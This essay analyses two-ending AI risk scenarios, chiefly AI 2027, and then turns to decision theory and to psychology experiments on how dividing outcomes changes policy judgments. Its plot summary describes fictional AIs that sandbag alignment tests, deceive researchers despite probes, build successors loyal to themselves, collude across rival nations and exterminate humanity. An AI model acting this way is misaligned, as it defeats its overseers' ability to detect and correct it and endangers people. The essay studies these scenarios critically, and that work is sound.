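# How two-ending AI risk scenarios shape policy conclusions

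## What a two-ending AI scenario is, and the example of AI 2027

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could unfold, though not necessarily the most likely way. Military planners and governments write scenarios to prepare for events that have no close precedent, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. "There is a 40% chance that AI will write most software by 2030" is a forecast. A story in which one company reaches that point in a particular month, and the president watches nervously, is a scenario, even if its author expects something close to it to happen.

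Some of the most widely read AI scenarios follow a single storyline up to a decision and then give two endings. The event or decision after which a story divides is called its branch point, and dividing it there into exactly two endings is called binary branching. Binary branching shows readers what might depend on a decision, which a single storyline cannot do. But it presents only two of a great many possible futures, and usually one is far better than the other.

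The leading example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, among other things. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the promised sequel stalled while Kokotajlo was a researcher at OpenAI, because his job limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 after a well-publicised dispute and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

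Readers need two more terms to follow the plot. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Misalignment means that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend.

### The storyline up to the branch point

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI systems that are good at AI research, so each system speeds up work on the next. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China starts to nationalise its AI research that summer, and in February 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human and no longer reasons in English, so people cannot simply read its thinking. Agent-4 follows in September. Some 300,000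 copies run at about 50 times human speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain has a written specification of the goals and rules its models should follow, but training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-3 already had a mild form of the problem and told people what they wanted to hear. Agent-4 understands that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company. It intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

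AI 2027 tells the reader all this outright, but the people at OpenBrain have only indirect evidence. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, which is odd unless the undisturbed copies were deliberately underperforming. Probes, which are detectors trained to pick up particular topics in a model's internal activity, keep flagging deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models indicate that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably remove or detect scheming. Each finding has an innocent explanation. Probes give false alarms, and the experiments show that scheming could go unnoticed, not that it is happening.

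The warning is stronger in the short summary on the *AI 2027* website than in the full story. In the summary, researchers discover before the decision that the AI has been lying about its research into how models work internally. In the full story, they establish this only after the decision, and only in one of the endings. Someone who reads only the summary will therefore think the decision makers had better evidence, and less excuse for ignoring it, than they do in the full story.

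In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring. Many committee members also have a personal stake, since they would lose power in a slowdown. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings under the heading "Choose Your Ending".

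### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains the model a little and amends the specification, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November, a frightened Chinese government offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and the American president turns it down. By the end of 2027, superintelligence has arrived, and senior officials and legislators spend hours a day taking advice from Agent-5. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

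For a while, the outcome looks like success. New medicines arrive weekly, and people who lose their jobs are well provided for. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government that the other side is arming, and both countries rapidly build robots and weapons. In 2029 the AIs arrange a peace treaty, really a bargain between two misaligned systems, under which a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that humans are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots go on to settle the solar system, while human genomes and brain scans remain in storage.

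### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, two of the ten committee members vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about past work, and the copies contradict one another. This exposes the deception, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it cannot plot for long without leaving traces in its written reasoning. From those traces the researchers learn how to train Safer-2, which has the intended goals.

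The slowdown ending involves less delay than its name suggests. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers over industry to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Talks with China in December 2027 achieve nothing, and two months later the president rejects a compromise in favour of outright victory. Some alignment researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the superintelligent model, but do not get it.

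The danger passes because Safer-4 turns out to have the right goals and its misaligned Chinese counterpart is willing to betray its own government. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly agrees to cooperate in return for a share of the resources in space. Over the following years poverty disappears and many diseases become curable, while wealth inequality soars. In 2030 a bloodless, AI-assisted coup brings elections to China, and countries join a world government called the United Nations that is obviously controlled by the United States.

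The Oversight Committee controls the AIs. By then it consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. It gives both major parties equal access to AI advice during the 2028 election. AI 2027 argues that this arrangement cannot last. Either the committee gives up its power, perhaps to Congress first and later to the wider public, or it uses the AIs to subvert or end democracy, in which case it could probably rule indefinitely. AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible, so the hopeful ending contains a second fork, which the story leaves open.

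Readers can fairly disagree about how good this ending is. AI 2027's own summary describes the committee as using its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with the team on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so on their reading neither ending is good.

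### How the authors wrote the endings, and their warnings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They say they reached this ending without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added a second branch because they also wanted to depict something more hopeful that started from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in *AI 2027*'s notes that this branch was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation.

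The race ending of AI 2027 describes what seems most likely to happen next. For the slowdown ending, AI 2027 fixes the outcome in advance, with humans still in control, and looks for the most likely route to it from the branch point. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would most likely happen if the committee voted to slow down. The slowdown ending could be the best available account of how humans keep control and still be an unusual result of such a vote.

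*AI 2027* presents itself as a forecast, not a recommendation. It does not endorse many of the actions in either ending, and it calls the slowdown ending optimistic about how easily researchers could solve the technical problem of alignment. It describes that ending as a best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles. It does take the view that voting to slow down is better than voting to race. The same writers published their recommendations later in *AI 2040* (July 2026), which calls for an international deal and a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

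Calling AI 2027 a forecast also needs some qualification. The authors aimed for predictive accuracy, but they say that they depict one of many possible futures and that they explored many other branches. In his introduction, which a forum user named Manuel reposted, Kokotajlo hopes more modestly that the story will "rhyme with reality". The title has also caused confusion. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that 2027 was roughly the mode, or most likely year, in the authors' estimates for the arrival of human-level general AI. Their medians, the dates by which each author gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

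Parts of the story can be checked as a forecast because they include numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But a good record on the pace of progress would be little evidence for the endings, because checking computing power or coding skill can't establish what would follow a 6–4 vote.

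### Choices, outcomes and the link between them

A two-ending scenario combines three separate assumptions: two choices are available, two outcomes are possible, and each choice leads to one of those outcomes. Any one of these assumptions can be right even if the others are wrong.

In AI 2027, the committee can continue or slow down, but it also considers a compromise from the chief executive, and both sabotage and a treaty come up in the debate. Later in the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a complete pause, a merged international project and an international regulator, but adopt none of them. The story ends in either extinction or a prosperous world under a small committee, but many outcomes are possible between catastrophe and lasting success, such as a serious AI disaster from which humanity recovers.

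The link is the hardest of the three to see because it is never stated in the story. It consists of two conditional probabilities: the probability of catastrophe if the committee votes to continue, and the probability if it votes to slow down. A reader who takes the two endings as the results of the two votes is in effect setting the first at 1 and the second at 0. The difference between these probabilities measures how much the vote changes the risk. If they were really 0.6 and 0.5, the story could still have the same two endings, but the vote would matter much less than the contrast between the endings suggests.

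Even with only two choices and two outcomes there are four combinations, and the story tells two of them.

| Vote | Catastrophe | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The race ending | Not told: for example, the alarm was false or the fixes worked |
| Slow down | Not told: for example, Safer-4 is misaligned and nobody notices | The slowdown ending |

*AI 2027* itself gives reasons to take seriously the combinations it leaves out. In a side note, it allows that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explains in a comment under the LessWrong post *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. The catastrophe therefore requires a technical failure as well as a vote. In the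 slowdown ending, the alignment team knows that it has one chance to get Safer-4 right and could not detect a mistake until too late. The good outcome also depends on luck and decisions months after the vote, including the committee's own restraint.

A careful reader can distinguish the choices, the outcomes and the link between them, but whether most readers do is an empirical question. No known experiment has given some people an AI scenario with two endings and others the same scenario with several. Such an experiment could look for three effects. The two-ending form may change beliefs about likelihood, for instance by leading readers to treat the endings as about equally probable, even though AI 2027 describes one as more plausible. It may shift support towards whatever policy shares a name with the better ending. It may also change which options readers consider. For example, someone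 who has just weighed a vote to race against a vote to slow down may never ask whether the two governments could have signed a treaty a year earlier.

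## How a split into two outcomes can change the policy that looks best

Expected value is a standard way to compare policies when their results are uncertain. For each policy, multiply the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the products:

EV(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × V(outcome)

P(outcome | policy) is the probability of an outcome if the government adopts that policy, and V is the outcome's value. To use the formula, an analyst must divide all possible outcomes into categories that do not overlap. This division is called a partition. The formula works with any number of categories, but the choice of partition can change which policy looks best, even if nobody changes their mind about what is likely to happen.

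### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between racing to build superintelligence and slowing down, and that five outcomes are possible. The extremes are catastrophe and flourishing. Between them are permanent authoritarian control, a muddled mix of partial failures and successes, and recoverable harm (a serious disaster that humanity gets over). The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

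| Outcome | Value | Probability if racing | Probability if slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Permanent authoritarian control | 30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Muddled outcome | 50 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Recoverable harm | 70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A value of 50 for the muddled outcome means that the government is indifferent between having it for certain and taking an even chance of flourishing or catastrophe. With these numbers, slowing scores 45.5 and racing scores 37. Slowing scores higher despite a smaller chance of flourishing because it replaces much of the risk of catastrophe with chances of authoritarian control and muddled outcomes, which have some value.

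If an analyst merges the five outcomes into two, failure worth 0 and success worth 100, each policy's score is its percentage chance of success. The analyst has to choose one of four places to divide failure from success.

| What counts as success | Racing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing only | 15 | 10 |
| Flourishing and recoverable harm | 35 | 25 |
| Those two and the muddled outcome | 45 | 60 |
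| Everything except catastrophe | 55 | 85 |

Racing looks better under the two stricter definitions of success, and slowing looks better under the two looser ones. The probabilities are the same throughout, so the ranking changes only because different outcomes count as success. Two officials who agree on every probability could recommend opposite policies because one counts a muddled outcome as failure and the other counts it as survival.

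The error comes from treating everything in a category as equally good. In the second row, only flourishing and recoverable harm count as success. Successes have about the same average value under both policies, 83 for racing and 82 for slowing. But failures average about 12 under racing, where they are usually catastrophes, and about 33 under slowing, where they are usually muddled outcomes or authoritarian control. Scoring every failure as 0 leaves out this difference, which is the main advantage of slowing.

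Merging everything except catastrophe has the opposite effect. The same policy wins as in the full calculation, but the margin is exaggerated because the survivors of a race end up better off on average (67) than the survivors of a slowdown (54). Merging can also make the wrong policy win. Suppose that permanent authoritarian control is worth only 5, and that slowing makes it more likely, so that the probabilities for slowing are 0.15, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 in the order of the table. Racing now wins by 34.5 to 32.5 when all five outcomes are counted separately, but slowing still wins by 85 to 55 when everything except catastrophe is merged.

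Neither change alone would reverse the ranking. If authoritarian control is worth 5 but the probabilities stay the same, slowing still scores higher, 39.25 to 34.5. If the probabilities change but authoritarian control is still worth 30, slowing scores higher by 42.5 to 37. With the new probabilities, slowing scores lower only if authoritarian control is worth less than about 11.7. People disagree about that value, as the conflicting readings of AI 2027's slowdown ending show.

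A story with two endings may leave out intermediate outcomes instead of merging them. Suppose a reader considers only catastrophe and flourishing and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Flourishing then has a probability of 0.25 under racing (0.15 out of 0.60) and 0.40 under slowing (0.10 out of 0.25), so slowing looks better. These figures are the same in both versions of the example because the versions differ only in the intermediate outcomes, yet slowing is the better policy in the first version and racing is better in the second.

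### Savage's small worlds

Nobody can list every possible future, so any partition leaves something out. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called such a simplified description of a decision a "small world". In his theory, a person chooses among acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. Taken to its limit, the theory would require someone to list every state and choose a plan for the rest of their life in a single decision. Savage thought this was ridiculous and pointed out that people cannot even plan a picnic that way. In practice, they have to isolate small problems and apply the theory to those.

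One of Savage's examples shows how a finer description of the states can change a decision. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he is unsure only whether the egg is rotten, there are two states. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage said, the analysis needs four states, one for each combination of answers to these two questions.

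Savage gave no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose a six-egg omelette is worth 100, a five-egg omelette 80 and a ruined one 0, and washing the saucer subtracts 5. The chance of a rotten egg is 10%. If a rotten egg in the bowl always ruins the omelette, using the saucer scores 93 and using the bowl scores 90. Now suppose there is an even chance that a rotten egg would do little damage and leave an omelette worth 80. The bowl then scores 94 and becomes the better choice. The man's preferences are the same, but the ranking changed because he split the rotten-egg state into two states with different consequences.

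Savage also noticed that the consequences in a small world are usually uncertain themselves. He imagined a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and a family illness could make him regret buying any car. "The convertible" is therefore a label for a whole range of possible lives, just as "humanity keeps control of AI" is a label for a much wider range of possible futures.

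In Savage's technical treatment, this uncertainty can distort the probabilities that an observer infers from a person's ranking of acts. The ranking itself stays correct, because Savage defined preferences in the small world to match preferences in the full one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Jones thinks his holiday is 50% likely, and that the convertible is worth 30 points more to him than the sedan if he gets the holiday and 10 points more if he doesn't, for an average of 20. A ticket that pays the convertible if he gets the holiday and the sedan otherwise is worth 15 points more than the sedan (half of 30). A lottery with a 75% chance of the convertible and a 25% chance of the sedan is also worth 15 points more (three-quarters of 20). Jones is therefore indifferent between the ticket and the lottery, and an observer who treats the cars as fixed prizes will conclude that he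 thinks the holiday is 75% likely.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if the probabilities inferred from preferences are the real ones, and a pseudo-microcosm if the preferences merely look consistent. In a microcosm, the average difference in value between any two consequences must be the same whichever small-world event occurs. Jones's holiday fails this condition, but a lottery drawn from a drum normally meets it, because the number on a ticket has no bearing on how useful a car is. Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead people in practice, but he could not find a usable test for one and called that "ground for caution".

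The merged AI example goes wrong more directly than Savage's. It gives "success" a fixed value of 100 where he would have used its true average value, so the ranking of policies itself can be wrong. But the cause is similar. The value of a broad category depends on something the description leaves out, which is the holiday for Jones and the policy that led to the success in the AI example.

The five-outcome model is also a small world. Its "muddled outcome" could cover anything from a long recession to a regional war, and splitting it might reverse the ranking again. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that modern followers of Savage apply his theory in all circumstances, although Savage himself restricted it to small worlds. AI policy is very far from a small world, which is a good reason to distrust any exact score, including the 45.5 above. This doesn't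 favor two categories over five, because the coarser description has the same problem to a greater degree.

### Bostrom's rule

Some philosophers have deliberately defended a two-way division. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that so many people could live well in the future that the risk of losing that future matters far more than any delay in reaching it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that such a utilitarian could simplify "maximise expected utility" to "minimise existential risk".

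He later turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Maxipok thus divides outcomes into two categories, with a moral argument for doing so. It also removes the need for difficult comparisons, such as between a prosperous oligarchy and a poor democracy.

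In the worked example, the rule's result depends on what counts as drastic. If only the outcome labelled catastrophe counts, the rule favours slowing by 85% to 55% in both versions, which is the wrong answer in the second. But a permanent global dictatorship usually counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. If authoritarian control is also counted as bad, the chance of an OK outcome is 60% for slowing and 45% for racing in the first version, and 45% for both in the second. The rule then gives a tie in the second version, where the full calculation favours racing by two points. That is a much smaller mistake, so a sensible definition of catastrophe removes most of the problem in this case.

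### The objection that the future is not all-or-nothing

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the maxipok rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They say the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one close to zero and one very high, and that nothing anyone does can move the future out of those clusters. Bostrom himself had similarly said that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously.

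Their main counterexample is a world in which terrorists could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and lost diversity. Maxipok favours the world government. But if survival without the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it.

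The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the world government removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would come out ahead, 95 to 90. The counterexample shows that the rule can fail, but it doesn't show that the rule fails often, least of all for policies that reduce a large risk.

The Forethought paper includes a formula that makes this comparison precise. It splits the gain from a policy into two parts. Existential impact is the gain from changing the probability of catastrophe, and trajectory impact is the gain from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Writing P for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K for the average value of the future if that happens, the gain from switching from racing to slowing is:

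(P_slow − P_race) × K_race + P_slow × (K_slow − K_race)

Here, "catastrophe" means only the outcome worth 0. In the first version of the worked example, slowing has an existential impact of +20.2 and a trajectory impact of −11.7, so it is better by 8.5 points. In the second, the figures are +18.8 and −20.8, so slowing is worse by 2 points. A two-category analysis counts only the existential impact.

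Slowing raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 55% to 85%, so by the same formula it remains the better policy unless it lowers the average value of survival by more than about 35%. It lowers that average by 20% in the first version and by 39% in the second. Someone who thinks a slowdown would greatly reduce the risk of extinction therefore has reason to prefer racing only if they also expect the slowdown to do severe political harm.

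MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons why Dichotomy might be true. The first is that any civilisation good enough to survive will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. The second is that value has an upper limit, and most surviving civilisations come close to it. But there may be no limit to how bad a future can be, in which case futures could be spread widely below zero. They are least sure about the third reason, that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so that everything short of the best is worth almost nothing by comparison. Even then, they say, groups with different values could divide up the resources of space, and the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum.

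That last reply assumes fairly few groups. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a division among a vast number of groups would average out their differences. Most futures in which humanity survived would then have similar total value, and preventing extinction would again be the main priority.

Trajectory impact must also last to compete with extinction over the very long run. MacAskill and Assadi think it could, because advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, keeping backups and checking its goals against the original. They think the lock-in of some values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had earlier worked through Bostrom's argument step by step and reached a related conclusion. He argued that its premises support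 giving priority to the long-term future, but that this includes making small, lasting changes to humanity's path as well as preventing disasters.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied under the forum version that maxipok is a heuristic, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. Bostrom himself had described it as at best a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most of the things that could be locked in and lead away from the best futures would leave a world less than 10% as good, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. Authoritarian control would then be a catastrophe if it is worth 5, but not if it is worth 30. Much of the dispute is thus about how many of these futures would be above the 10% threshold. Another commenter defended maxipok on political grounds, arguing that America,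 China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

The objection seems right about the strong version of the rule. A policy that reduces the risk of extinction can do enough other damage to be a bad policy, and an analysis with only two categories cannot show this. But the rule still works fairly well as a first approximation, particularly if permanent dictatorship counts as a catastrophe.

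### When two categories are enough

Two categories rank policies reliably if the outcomes cluster near two values. Suppose that catastrophe is worth 0, authoritarian control 3, the muddled outcome 95, recoverable harm 97 and flourishing 100. With the original probabilities, slowing scores 58.6 and racing 44.2. Merging the bottom two outcomes into a category worth 0 and the top three into one worth 100 barely changes the scores, to 60 and 45. If no outcome is more than d points from the value assigned to its category, neither policy's score can be wrong by more than d, so the ranking is correct whenever the gap between the two-category scores is more than 2d. Here d is 5 and the gap is 15. In the original example, the muddled outcome was 50 points from either end of the scale, so there was no such guarantee.

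Whether the outcomes of advanced AI do cluster like this is an empirical question, on which expert opinion offers some evidence.

Two categories are also enough if the mixture of outcomes within each is the same whichever policy the government chooses, even if those outcomes vary widely. If survivors of a slowdown faced the same mixture of outcomes as survivors of a race, the average value of survival would be 67.3 for both, and the two policies would differ only in the probability of survival. Savage's theory includes the related principle that if two acts have the same consequences in some states of the world, those states should not affect the choice between them, however good or bad the consequences are.

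A split into two outcomes can therefore be good enough for one decision but not for another. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a person's limited picture of the world is adequate for assessing a given decision. An engineer choosing between two tests for hidden misalignment can probably consider only catastrophe and no catastrophe, because neither test is likely to change who governs afterwards. The committee in AI 2027 needs a finer split, because its vote affects both the chance of survival and the kind of society that survives.

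## Experiments on outcomes that are left out or lumped together

An analyst who finds a two-way split too coarse can add more categories. Readers of a two-ending scenario would have to do this themselves, by thinking of futures the story leaves out and giving them some probability. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1970s, mostly with everyday subjects such as cars and the weather.

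### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what people do when some branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, describes how they gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

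Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 39% of failures, and "all other problems" for 7.8%. A group that did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

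| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | Needed for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability into the last category, while the students moved 16%. The mechanics therefore did a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest in describing them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors and still adjusted too little.

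The figures in the last column come from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They show whether the groups were consistent with one another, but they don't measure how often batteries fail.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. There may likewise be many routes to an AI catastrophe, and the race ending of AI 2027 follows only one. A reader who takes it as a full account of the danger may forget other routes, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, and so underestimate the total risk. Leaving out intermediate outcomes, by contrast, should make both endings seem more likely.

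*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) distinguishes three possible explanations for the error. People may not think of causes that aren't shown. They may stretch the named branches to cover the missing ones, for instance by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. If trust is the reason, the students' answers were fairly sensible, and a reader of a scenario by well-known forecasters could just as reasonably suppose that the writers chose its two endings because the others mattered less.

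### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler dropped this requirement and attached judged probabilities to descriptions. Each description has some support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

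P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A second assumption concerns lists. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but the longer description usually has more support, because it brings to mind cases that people might otherwise overlook. Judging the two parts separately and adding the results usually gives more again:

s(homicide) ≤ s(by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger)

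It follows that people should judge an event more probable when its parts are spelled out, and less probable when its alternatives are. Tversky and Koehler's experimental evidence confirmed both predictions. Fischhoff and colleagues had already found an example of the first in the fault-tree research, where people judged a cause more important when its branch was split in two.

Some invented numbers show what this could mean for AI. Suppose a reader compares catastrophe with "some other outcome" and finds 3 units of support for each, so catastrophe gets 50%. A researcher then replaces "some other outcome" with the four other outcomes from the worked example in the previous section. The reader finds 1 unit of support for permanent authoritarian control, 1.5 each for a muddled outcome and for recoverable harm, and 2 for flourishing. These four now have 6 units between them, so catastrophe falls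 to 33%, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI. If the researcher had listed the four outcomes in a single phrase, catastrophe could have gotten anywhere from 33% to 50%.

According to Brenner and Koehler's *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, someone judging one possibility out of several lumps the others together, which weakens the apparent case for them and inflates the probability of the one being judged. If the person does this for each possibility in turn, the probabilities add up to more than 100%. In the example above, if every lump had half the support of its separate parts, the five outcomes would get 50%, 20%, 29%, 29% and 36%, a total of 164%.

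A total like that at least shows that there is an error. But with only two possibilities, the theory predicts that the two answers will add up to exactly 100%, so a reader who compares the race ending only with the slowdown ending could give consistent numbers while ignoring every other future.

Practical experience doesn't remove the effect. Thirty-two men with experience planning searches for missing people estimated where a fictional lost person was. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside it.

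Support theory distinguishes a list of this kind from a long, detailed story. The parts of a list are alternatives, so each one adds a way the event could happen. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, then Agent-4 designs its successor, and then the two AIs strike a bargain. All of these events must happen for the story to come true, so each added event makes the whole sequence less likely, even if it makes the story more persuasive.

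### The drift towards equal shares

The number of outcomes on a list also affects how likely each one seems. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They found this bias toward equal probabilities for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The usual explanations for the fault-tree results, such as forgetting the missing causes or misunderstanding the categories, could not fully account for the bias.

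The fault-tree results fit this idea reasonably well. Someone who gave every branch an equal share would put 14% under "all other problems" on the full tree, which has seven branches, and 25% on a shortened tree with four. To be consistent, they would have to put 57% there on the shortened tree, because the category now also covers the three removed branches. People's actual answers changed by amounts much closer to the 11-point increase than to the 43-point one.

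Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording alone can affect how people divide probability among outcomes. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across three such pairs of questions, 49% of the answers to the many-way wording were exactly the equal share for that number of possibilities (one in seven for the Sunday question), compared with 19% of the answers to the two-way wording.

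Those studies were small, with 20 to 74 students in each group. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Equal share, two-way wording | Equal share, many-way wording | Median, two-way wording | Median, many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
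| Weather, one day out of seven | 50% | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Sports, one result out of seven | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Business, one share out of 30 | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Weather, five days out of seven | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| A job offer, one candidate out of ten | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The many-way wording raised the answers to the five-day question. If it had simply made people cautious, it would have lowered those answers too. The drift also occurred in the job question, where participants had read part of a letter recommending the candidate, so it does not depend on complete ignorance.

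The effects were weaker than in 2003. Ding and Feldman found that average answers to the two weather questions and the job question differed by 5 to 12 percentage points, or 0.25 to 0.48 standard deviations. The sports result passed one statistical test and failed another, and the business result failed both.

The wording made no difference to people's choices in the replication. In the original study, 23% of people took a risky bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% took it when the wording suggested many. The replication's figures were 21% and 24%. However, Fox and Rottenstreich gave some participants real rewards that depended on their choices, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records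 the outcome as mixed.

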